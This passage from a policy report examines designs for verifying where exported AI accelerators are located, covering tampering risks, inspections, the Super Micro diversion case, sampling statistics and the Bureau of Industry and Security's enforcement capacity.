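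A government operator would have no sales to protect, and it could act on suspicious readings immediately. It could also combine them with information that it cannot share with a company. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, lists licensing data, intelligence and tips from industry among the sources BIS already uses. But foreign customers would have to let their machines answer servers run by the US government. Some would refuse, and others would face pressure from their own governments to refuse.

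A certified third-party contractor avoids the chip maker's conflict of interest and might be easier for foreign customers to accept. It could also serve several chip makers with the same landmarks. Its independence would depend on who chooses and pays it. If each chip maker could hire its own contractor, a lenient contractor might win more business, a familiar problem in financial auditing. A fee that BIS collects and distributes would reduce this risk. The contractor would also hold a list of where thousands of valuable chips are supposed to be, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would want.

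For export controls, CSET's recommendation seems the most sensible of the three, mainly because the company that controls the keys would not also control the timing evidence. The chain would still not be neutral, because BIS would certify the contractor.

### When the two sides are rival states

A seller and its customer can accept a fairly one-sided chain of trust. If Nvidia wrongly reports that a company in Malaysia has moved its chips, the company can show an inspector the machines, complain to regulators, sue or buy from someone else. Rival states have no court that both would obey, and each must consider that the other might deliberately misuse the system.

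China raised this concern in 2025, before Nvidia had announced its location software. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced accelerator for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". It asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

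Nvidia replied publicly on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should, because hackers could exploit a built-in control. It defended optional software for monitoring and diagnostics, used with the customer's knowledge and consent. The compulsory use of Fleet Intelligence conflicts somewhat with that position, since a cloud company that must install the software is hardly consenting freely.

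After the denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Beijing had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work. China also wants to support its own chip makers, so security may not have been the only motive.

Nvidia would have found it hard to prove its denial to a suspicious government. An H100's control registers hold settings and status data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested which of them software on the host machine could still read once the chip was in confidential mode. It found 1,042 readable fields with non-zero values and called on Nvidia to explain what they do and why they need to be accessible. This shows that capable outsiders with direct access to the chip could not fully establish how it works, though it is not evidence of a backdoor.

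Location verification makes the problem worse because it requires the chip to identify itself to a remote party and help that party work out where it is, which is part of what China objected to. A network-based design does not need a remote shutdown feature, but the flexHEG proposal would limit chips that could not confirm their location. Even without such a feature, Chinese officials would have to trust that the US government could not order Nvidia to sign firmware that added one.

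The United States would have similar doubts about a chain that China controlled. A Chinese cloud provider could sign a POE for a server in any location, and a landmark run by a Chinese agency could report a false time. Moving the landmarks to a neutral country would address the second problem, but both governments would still have to accept a device key that an American company had put into a closed chip.

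## How well does each design resist tampering by whoever holds the chips?

A device key proves which chip replied only if no one has extracted the key from that chip. The owner, whom the verifier is checking, holds the chip and controls the building, power and network. It can open a server in private and ruin a few chips while learning how they work.

Whoever holds the chips also has years to attack them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stays useful for advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Attackers may find a new method in that time, and updates often cannot fix hardware flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that insecure chips may need replacing.

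### Three levels of opponent

A reseller wants to profit from selling chips and has few engineers. Avellar and Grunewald say it might forge documents, move a serial-number label from one chip to another, or hand over a replica with the right label. It is unlikely to extract a key from a chip by itself, but it could pay someone who has worked out how.

A well-funded company could hire specialist laboratories, buy information about firmware flaws and modify chips. Its main constraint is the need for secrecy. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to restrict such a scheme to a few trusted employees and a few devices that the company could report as lost. But this limit is not very strict. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests.

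A state could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering and keep their work secret by law. If it helped design or make the protective hardware, it could also plant a weakness there. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a state that cheats covertly from one that openly breaks an agreement. An openly defiant state has no need to fake a location because it can stop responding to location checks. The verifier would then learn only that the chips were not responding.

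Petrie and Aarne do not expect any protection to be perfect. They want cheating to cost more than it is worth, which depends heavily on the cost per chip. As an invented example, suppose a smuggler earns $10,000 by diverting an accelerator, and copying its key takes $50,000 of laboratory work. The smuggler loses money, although a state that wants the computing power might still pay. If practice brings the cost of copying a key down to $1,000, smuggling becomes profitable for almost anyone. A single successful laboratory attack is therefore weak evidence of the smuggling risk until somebody knows what the attack would cost per chip after a thousand repetitions.

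### What a copied key does

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur copies the key from a registered accelerator onto an ordinary server in the same building, then ships the accelerator to Shenzhen. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a nonce, and the server signs and returns it within 1 millisecond. The verifier correctly concludes that the signer is within 150 km of the landmark, but the signer is the server. The accelerator takes no part in the exchange and may not have an internet connection.

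Relaying messages to a chip elsewhere would add a detectable delay, but a machine with a copy of the chip's key can answer without that delay. More landmarks or more precise timing wouldn't help, because they would only give a more exact location for the machine that answered, not for the chip.

A copied key can also defeat a local check. A dummy in the rack could use it to sign an auditor's challenge, without the hidden connection that a sock puppet needs. The verifier might notice if two machines answered with the same key, but the diverted chip doesn't have to answer.

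Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security issue for this kind of location check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that a verifier could challenge hardware every few seconds, which would leave little time to modify it unnoticed, but they add that this works only if the owner has not copied the keys. To guard against copying, they suggest that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors attend the installation, though neither measure protects the key in the years after installation.

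The key may not be safe in those years. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia's confidential-computing features are not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Researchers with this access have extracted attestation keys from commercial server processors. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes major weaknesses in the protected environments that depend on these keys.

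Regular firmware updates would help a little. A thief who had copied only an Nvidia processor's attestation key probably could not use it after the next update, but a copy of the secret fused into the chip would still work.

### Identifying a chip by its physical traits

A key is a number, so it can be copied perfectly, but the small irregularities of a manufactured chip are harder to reproduce. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on authenticating devices, a hardware fingerprint must vary enough between devices to single one out and remain stable enough over time and under changing conditions. The paper describes such fingerprints as inherently less secure than dedicated security hardware, but much cheaper and easier to use at scale.

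Tee and Happel developed a way to fingerprint AI accelerators using only software. Their program makes a chip's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. That order differs between chips. The verifier sends a number called a seed, which determines how long each block waits and which of its threads takes part. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

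The test used 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. Each chip ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Eight of every ten runs served as the chip's registered record, and the other two as later checks. Matching each check to the closest record identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

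This result is promising for a program that anyone can install, but a test of 24 chips is too small to be conclusive. Those chips form only 276 pairs, while 100,000 chips would form about 5 billion, so two chips would be far more likely to look alike. The confidence intervals also appear to treat the runs as independent, although they came from the same 24 chips, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even if the interval for the better method is accurate, it allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 misidentified chips in one round of checks on 100,000.

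Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not shown that a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use. Transport matters especially because the manufacturer would record the fingerprint before the sale, and even a chip that no one tampers with then has to travel to its buyer.

Recording the fingerprints would also take time. A weekly check with a fresh seed would use 260 seeds in five years. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording would take the manufacturer about 100 minutes per chip. Daily checks would raise that to nearly 12 hours. The manufacturer would then have to keep the records secret, since an owner who stole them could answer the checks without the chip.

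The method also assumes that nobody can simulate the chip quickly enough to answer in its place. Tee and Happel want other researchers to try to break the method and suggest developing several fingerprinting programs so that an owner could not prepare for all of them.

This fingerprint, like the one in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, is too slow for remote timing, so it can only partly make up for a copied key. In the earlier example, the server in Kuala Lumpur could answer the landmark with the copied key and forward the fingerprint request to Shenzhen, but the smuggler would have to keep the accelerator online and ready to run the program. A fingerprint might be more useful to an on-site auditor, who could disconnect the server from its network and see whether the right answer still arrives.

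### Enclosures that reveal or respond to opening

Another approach is to stop the owner from reaching the key. Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to build the sealed enclosure around a flexHEG accelerator.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it could be the quickest design to develop. But it reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If an inspector comes every March and the owner opens the enclosure in April, a copied key could be in use for 11 months before anyone finds out.

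A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately. For example, cutting a conductive mesh in its walls changes the mesh's electrical properties. Sensors detect the change, and the device erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off, including during shipping.

A third option uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from an object's irregularities. The device would measure the enclosure wall to compute its key, so damage to the wall would destroy the key. This needs no battery, but computing the key might take seconds. Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors, which can respond in milliseconds.

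Erasing the key prevents a false answer about location, but the smuggler might still be able to use the accelerator in Shenzhen. The verifier must therefore be willing to investigate when a chip stops responding. Disabling the accelerator makes it useless to the smuggler, but a faulty sensor could then destroy an honest owner's hardware. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 annually.

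Heat makes all of these enclosures harder to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective boundary, or the boundary has to fit between the chip and its cooling plate. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering air openings with a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) identifies a weakness in an earlier radio-sensing design, which assumed that attackers could not predict how their actions would alter the signal. It argues that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure and practise on it.

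A larger enclosure is easier to fit but more likely to need opening for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a sealed server with eight accelerators has a 3.5% chance of needing a replacement within a year, and a sealed rack of 72 has a 28% chance. The maker could include spare accelerators and leave the failed ones inside, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, but the owner would have to pay for the spares.

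Existing products are somewhat encouraging. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. However, these devices protect small security processors, not accelerators, which run hot. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

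According to a recruitment post by jonathan h, Happel's company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. He therefore stands to gain commercially if unprotected keys are weak, although fingerprinting would partly compete with his product.

An enclosure protects a key only after someone seals the enclosure. An owner who has already had the chip for a year may have copied its key, so the verifier would need a new key created after sealing. Scher and Thiergart note that fitting enclosures to existing accelerators requires temporary physical access. They estimate one to two years for development and another year for mass production and retrofitting.

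### Watching the rack and the room

A camera does not rely on a secret in the chip, so it can still detect an accelerator's removal after somebody has copied the accelerator's key. It also works when the accelerator is switched off. An endorser on a rack could be shipped to another country, but it would be very hard to move the room that a camera monitors.

Harack and colleagues propose overlapping sensors, including ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, along with monitoring of doors and other places that equipment has to pass through. Inspectors would work intensively at the start to establish what is in the building, then return occasionally. Harack and colleagues argue that owners might accept this because most such sensors reveal nothing about what the chips are computing. But power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI model,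 so the verifier should receive only totals over longer periods.

Avellar and Grunewald draw on nuclear monitoring, where inspectors leave cameras in housings that reveal tampering. They recommend placing each camera in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. Each camera would sign its pictures with its own key. They also describe a laser curtain, which scans a boundary around the guarded equipment and detects anything that crosses it. An owner who replaced the video with an AI-generated feed would also have to defeat the scanner.

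A camera's signature has the same limits as a chip's. It shows which camera produced the pictures, but the camera may be pointing at a staged rack, and its key is in the owner's building. However, there are far fewer cameras than chips, so the verifier can spend more on protecting each one.

Seals are cheaper and work best in large numbers. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently learned to defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could open a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. If an owner who opens and restores a seal has a 95% chance of fooling a later inspection, the chance of getting away with ten seals is 60%, but with 100 it is only 0.6%, assuming the attempts are independent. A company that wants one key for research therefore runs less risk of detection than a smuggler who wants to move a whole installation.

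Repairs are the obvious cover for either of them. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, a site with 20,000 accelerators would legitimately remove about 90 each year. The verifier would have to account for each removal and for everyone who opened a rack to make it.

Some data centres may install much of this equipment for their own protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for sites that hold valuable AI models, specifies shielded rack enclosures and controlled vestibules at every entrance. These keep out thieves and spies, but a location verifier is concerned about the owner, who controls the doors and the logs. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) suggests giving third parties access to tamper-evident cameras and verifiable entry records, and combining these with machine attestation. He says much of the technology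 exists, but regulators cannot require it until someone writes precise standards.

### What each design has to protect

| Design | In the owner's building | Elsewhere | What one successful break gives the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-located (visit) | Each chip's key, and the chip's place in the rack between visits | The auditor's device and its key | A false location for one chip, or for every chip endorsed with a stolen auditor's key |
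| Co-located (installed) | The endorser, its position, and its link to each chip | Nothing, unless the endorser needs an outside position signal | False locations for every chip the endorser covers |
| Network-based | Each chip's key | The landmarks | A false location for one chip, or for many if the break is at a landmark |
| Hybrid (chain) | The endorser and its link to each chip | The landmarks | False locations for every chip the endorser covers |
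| Hybrid (parallel, both checks must pass) | Each chip's key, and the endorser | The landmarks | Often nothing, unless both checks rely on the same key |

The network-based design leaves the least equipment with the owner, but it depends on thousands of device keys stored in hardware that was mostly designed for speed. An attacker would have to copy the key from each chip separately, which should stop most resellers, but it is doubtful that this would stop a company with a good laboratory. If copying a key becomes cheaper, the design has no other protection.

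The chip owner normally can't tamper with landmarks, but may be able to tamper with their replies if the device does the timing itself, as flexHEG allows. Scott Best of the chip designer Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a system that locates itself by pinging public servers can be spoofed inside a private data centre. His remedy is authenticated connections. The landmark's key then needs protection too, because an owner with a copy could run a false landmark nearby.

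With an installed endorser, the verifier has to guard the endorser rather than each accelerator. The endorser can be a small, cool and fairly slow device, similar to existing products with high FIPS 140 ratings. It does not have to change with each generation of accelerators, and an inspector can examine one box much more thoroughly than 1,000 chips. If a protected box costs $20,000 and covers 1,000 accelerators, that is $20 per accelerator.

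But a single endorser for 1,000 chips is then the most valuable target in the building. If diverting one chip is worth $10,000 to a smuggler, a false endorsement for all 1,000 is worth $10 million, so an attack that costs $1 million would be profitable. To deter the same smuggler, the endorser has to be about 1,000 times as expensive to break as a single chip. Using ten endorsers with 100 chips each would reduce the gain from breaking one to $1 million, provided that breaking one did not make the others much easier to break. The verifier could also require endorsers from different makers to agree, so that a flaw in one product would not be enough to fool it.

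Protecting the endorser does not by itself protect its link to the chips. If the endorser recognises chips by their device keys, a dummy with a copied key can pass as a real chip without anyone touching the endorser. One seal around both the endorser and the accelerators would fix this by removing the need to rely on the keys, but it would bring back the problems of cooling and repairs.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) face a similar choice in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which is about checking what a data centre computes. They would monitor the data centre's connections to the outside world through a gateway instead of modifying every accelerator. They doubt that rival states could ever fully trust a single chip, and cite a survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly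 capable opponent. So in their design, each side uses its own equipment and can observe the other's output.

Two endorsers, one from each state, could similarly keep either side from issuing a false result through its own device, but both would still be in the owner's building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the site so that no traffic can bypass the gateway, and they leave that problem to others. An endorser also requires physical monitoring, because even a well-protected box cannot detect whether somebody has replaced the chips at the other end of its cables.

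## How much physical inspection does each design need?

An inspector can see whether someone has replaced the chips at the end of a cable, but visits are slow and expensive, and few people are available to make them. The number of visits a design needs therefore affects how practical it is.

### Four occasions for a visit

An inspector may visit a site to enrol chips, to install an endorser, to check periodically that nothing has changed, or to investigate an alarm.

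Enrolling a chip means recording its device key, its owner and where it should be. For a new chip, the maker can record the key in the factory and the owner can declare the site, so nobody has to visit. Someone has to inspect the site if the owner has already had the chip long enough to copy its key, or if a local endorser needs a record of which chips are connected to it.

Someone the verifier trusts should install the endorser, because an owner working alone could put it in the wrong building or connect it to dummy chips. Periodic checks then confirm that the endorser, its seals and the chips are still in place.

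| Design | Enrolling chips | Installing an endorser | Periodic check | Investigating an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-located (visit) | Yes | No | Yes, whenever the auditor's statement expires | Yes |
| Co-located (installed) | Yes, to confirm which chips it covers | Yes | Yes, but less often | Yes |
| Network-based | Not for new chips | No | Not strictly, though random visits help | Yes |
| Hybrid (chain) | Not if the factory seals the endorser in with the chip | Not if the factory does it | Yes, to examine the seals | Yes |
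| Hybrid (parallel) | As for its local check | As for its local check | As for its local check | Yes |
| Hybrid (escalation) | Not for new chips | No | Only random visits | Yes |

Every design needs visits to investigate alarms. A network-based design could run for years without any other visits, which is probably its greatest practical advantage. But chips that are in storage or switched off can't reply, so someone may have to locate those in person.

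### What an inspector does on site

Avellar and Grunewald describe a four-step on-site inspection that either BIS or an accredited auditor could carry out. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspector. On site, the inspector compares the number of chips with the records, reads the serial numbers of a random sample, checks that the equipment works and looks for signs of tampering on the labels. The inspector takes photographs marked with the time and place, then writes a report listing any discrepancies.

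Because serial numbers are easy to forge, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for screening, then confirming the result with a signed attestation from a chip that is switched on. An auditor could get the attestation by connecting a cable and sending a fresh challenge, as in Richardson's procedure, although checking each machine would take longer.

An inspection can be useful even if the records are poor. If a company is supposed to have 20,000 accelerators at a site and the inspector finds a building with room for only 2,000, the inspector can tell that most of them aren't there without checking serial numbers.

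### Checks that avoid the journey

A remote video inspection uses fixed cameras like those described in the previous section. At a scheduled time, the company connects them to a live session over an encrypted link that the auditor controls. The auditor makes unscripted requests, so the company cannot simply play a recording. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer cameras built to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, but these are not on sale. They found one commercial model with suitable security hardware, but could not confirm that it embeds the time and the camera's location in its video.

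In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera, so no fixed cameras are needed. The auditor can ask the employee to open a particular rack, show certain serial numbers or hold up a newly chosen code. These requests make it hard to use a prepared video, but they do not prove which building the employee is in. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the camera to sign its position and the time, which makes forgery harder but not impossible.

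Random return requests let inspectors check chips without travelling. The verifier picks a serial number from a register and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff check it and return it. The staff need training to recognise replicas and swapped labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

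| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only for setup | Relatively established |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |

These ratings are again Avellar and Grunewald's own judgements. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade even for a well-resourced buyer linked to a state, and "medium" means that a sophisticated opponent could find a way around it.

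CSET has a lower opinion of return requests. It considers remote timing more robust than mail-in or video inspections, and recommends combining remote timing with physical visits to follow up leads.

The return deadline may be the main weakness. The flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could in principle fly a chip back and post it from Malaysia within 48 hours. The smuggler would have to remove the chip from a working server and get it through customs twice without attracting attention, which might be manageable for one chip but not for 50. Return requests also conflict with sealed enclosures, because the owner would have to break the seal to remove the chip.

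CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that each check in a return programme would cost about $200, mostly for shipping and staff time, on top of fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year for staff, equipment and spare chips. The total would be about $22,000 per check at 500 checks a year, or about $2,400 at 5,000. The burden on owners would be small, because CNAS proposes checking only one chip in 2,000 (0.05%) each year. The supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaces about nine times that share (0.45%) because of faults.

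### The Super Micro case

The indictment over replica servers mentioned earlier dates from March 2026. In it, US prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The conspirators allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China, then filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas in case anyone came to look for the real ones.

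Allegedly, the manufacturer's compliance team audited a warehouse in August 2025, and the US Department of Commerce later inspected one where some of the same replicas were on display. Before the Commerce inspection, Ting-Wei Sun, one of the defendants, allegedly worked with a broker to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, using a hair dryer. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates these preparations to December 2025 and says the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

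Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man had not appeared in court by then (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company itself is not a defendant. In December, prosecutors charged another man and alleged that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company discussed earlier, and its customers (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). No court has yet tested the details of the replicas at trial, so they remain allegations.

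If the allegations are true, counting the servers and reading their serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas, because they were there to pass those checks. Examining the stickers for damage might have helped. Checking the identity of everyone present might have helped too, since Avellar and Grunewald say one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Switching on a few servers would have exposed non-working replicas. But the servers were supposedly in storage, so an inspector would not have expected them to be running. To test one, the inspector would have had to unpack it and connect it to a suitable power supply, which a warehouse may not have.

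Having the machine itself sign a challenge is a stronger test. The inspector could choose a box at random, have the server set up on a bench away from any network, and have its accelerators sign a fresh nonce. A smuggler could put an old computer inside a replica to make it start up convincingly, but it would not have the right device keys. To pass, the replica would need copied keys or a hidden radio link to the real server, and either would cost far more than a sticker. The inspector would need to test only a few machines. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one.

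Remote timing alone would not have raised an alarm, because a server still in its box is not expected to respond to a landmark. A deadline for coming online would change that. For example, if a licence had required every chip to respond within 90 days of delivery, servers delivered in 2024 would have been overdue well before the August 2025 audit.

### How many chips to check

An inspector who wants to know whether chips are missing from a large stock does not have to examine all of them. Let f be the fraction missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a chance of 1 − f of being where it should be, so the chance that n chips are all in place is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, this has to be no more than 5%, which gives

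n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the chips are missing, n is 299.

| Share missing | Number missing from a stock of 1 million | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing fraction. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks are enough to detect a 1% loss from 1 million chips or 10 million. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips. To detect a loss of 10,000 chips from the larger stock, which is 0.1%, a regulator needs ten times as many checks.

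CNAS calculates this way, starting from the 10,000 chips that might go into one large AI cluster. It accepts 90% confidence, which takes 229 checks in a stock of 1 million chips, and assumes a new round of checks every six months. That comes to about 460 checks a year, or nearly 5,000 if the stock grows to 10 million.

A clean result also doesn't rule out substantial smuggling. If all 299 chips are in place, the regulator can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the stock is missing, but several thousand chips could still be missing from a stock of 1 million.

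The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, only half of the missing chips are detectable, and the sample needed to detect a 1% loss grows from 299 to 598. A signed challenge may therefore save work overall, even though each check takes longer.

It also assumes that the inspector chooses each chip independently, which is awkward when chips are concentrated in data centres. Suppose that 100 data centres have equal numbers of chips, and one has secretly sold all of its chips. An inspector who checks 100 chips at each of three randomly chosen sites examines 300 chips, but has only a 3% chance of visiting the empty data centre. A random sample of individual chips would cover many more sites. If 1 million chips were spread evenly over 500 sites, 299 randomly chosen chips would be at about 225 of them.

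Return requests avoid this problem because the chips travel separately, and remote timing avoids it by checking every online chip. For visits, it makes more sense to choose sites at random, with larger sites more likely to be chosen, and to count everything on arrival.

### Why the register must be complete

An inspector can only sample chips that are on the register. Suppose exporters have shipped 1,010,000 chips, the register contains 1 million, and smugglers have taken the 10,000 that nobody registered. About 1% of the chips are missing, but every chip in the sample will be in place, whether the inspector checks 299 or 299,000.

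The United States doesn't have such a register. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS has export filings and licence applications, but these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. Most companies do not have to keep inventory logs, but approved data-centre operators, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year.

CNAS proposes that owners report every resale, loss and destruction to a central register. Resales between foreign companies would be the hardest to cover. Avellar and Grunewald think some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate. The chip maker could provide an independent count, since it certifies a device key for every chip it makes. If the register and the domestic sales records together contained fewer chips than the maker had certified, someone would have to account for the rest.

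A smuggler could also remove a chip from the register by reporting it as destroyed. Requiring the owner to return the broken chip would make this harder, though not if the owner claimed that a fire or flood had destroyed the whole site.

### What the Bureau can inspect

BIS already visits foreign buyers to confirm that they have the goods and are using them as agreed. Its inspectors abroad are called export control officers. In its response to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, BIS said it had 11 of these officers and one analyst in ten locations during fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Agents travelling from the United States also made some visits.

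The audit counted 2,988 checks in those two years, or about 1,500 a year, across all kinds of controlled products. That is at most about 125 a year for each person posted abroad. A single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*.

The table applies these figures to a hypothetical fleet of 1 million chips spread evenly over 500 sites, five of which have diverted their chips. The last row uses the same alarm rates as the earlier example of parallel checks.

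| Arrangement | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| Visiting auditor, with statements valid for six months | 1,000 a year |
| Installed endorser, inspected annually | 500 to install, then 500 a year |
| Remote timing, with a visit after each alarm | About 13 for each round of checks |

The visiting auditor alone would require two-thirds as many checks as BIS now makes worldwide. Only the last arrangement would fit easily within BIS's current capacity.

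A visit may also be inconclusive. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 94 ended as "unverified", which can mean that the officer could not find the company or get into the building. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found a different problem in checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong. Of 642 checks over five years, BIS had left 99 open in its records, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers learned this only through the audit.

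The Bureau of Industry and Security's budget is growing, but by less than it requested. It asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal year 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), and Congress approved $235 million (Torres, 2026). The Bureau's head told Congress that the requested money would help raise the number of export control officers from 12 to 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). There seems to be no public figure for how many officers it has hired since.

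For 2027, the Bureau has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions in total. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that this would pay for 40 more export control officers abroad. At the earlier rate of 125 checks each, they could do about 5,000 more checks a year. That would be enough for any of the three arrangements in the table, but the officers would also have to inspect machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else that BIS controls.

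### Accredited private auditors

Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, hire a private auditor to inspect them. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. Applicants could include large accounting firms, companies that already test and certify products, and new firms set up for the purpose. BIS could make audits a licence condition, or waive the licence requirement for buyers who used an approved auditor.

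The auditor would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the records and examine a few closely. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, or 420 in six months, would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within that time, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. The plan needs this many visits because detecting the diversion of any given chip is a much more demanding goal than finding one gap somewhere in the stock.

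Inspections would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That works out at about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve international travel and a day of testing servers. Grunewald treats it as an upper limit because competition should lead auditors to find cheaper methods. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would add only $25 a year to the cost of owning a chip worth about $50,000.

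A bigger concern is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor, which favours lenient firms. The same problem would arise with landmark contractors. The threat of losing accreditation would discourage leniency, but only if BIS sometimes repeats an auditor's inspections and compares the results. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need the equivalent of 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. Those staff would also need better records than BIS has now, since its managers did not notice when 23 of the Bureau's own checks never took place.

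## What network connection does each design need, and what does it cost to run?

An auditor who visits a site needs only a cable and a machine that is switched on. The other designs depend on a network, and some owners have good reasons not to connect their chips to one.

| Design | What has to be connected | How often | Can one gateway serve the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-located (visit) | Each chip to the auditor's device | At each visit | None needed |
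| Co-located (installed) | Each chip to the endorser, and the endorser to the verifier | Every few minutes inside the building, and as often as the verifier wants reports outside it | Yes |
| Network-based | Each chip to several landmarks | At each check, with repeats over hours or days if a reading looks wrong | Yes, if it only forwards messages |
| Hybrid (chain) | Each chip to the endorser, and the endorser to several landmarks | As above for each link | Yes, and the endorser can be the gateway |
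| Hybrid (parallel) | Whatever its local and remote checks need | As for each check | As for its remote check |
| Hybrid (escalation) | Each chip to several landmarks | As for the network-based design, plus visits | As for the network-based design |

Remote timing produces little traffic. If each of three landmarks times 1 million chips 20 times a week, the whole network carries 60 million exchanges a week, or about 100 per second. A few ordinary servers could probably handle that, so the number of landmarks depends mostly on geography, not on the number of chips.

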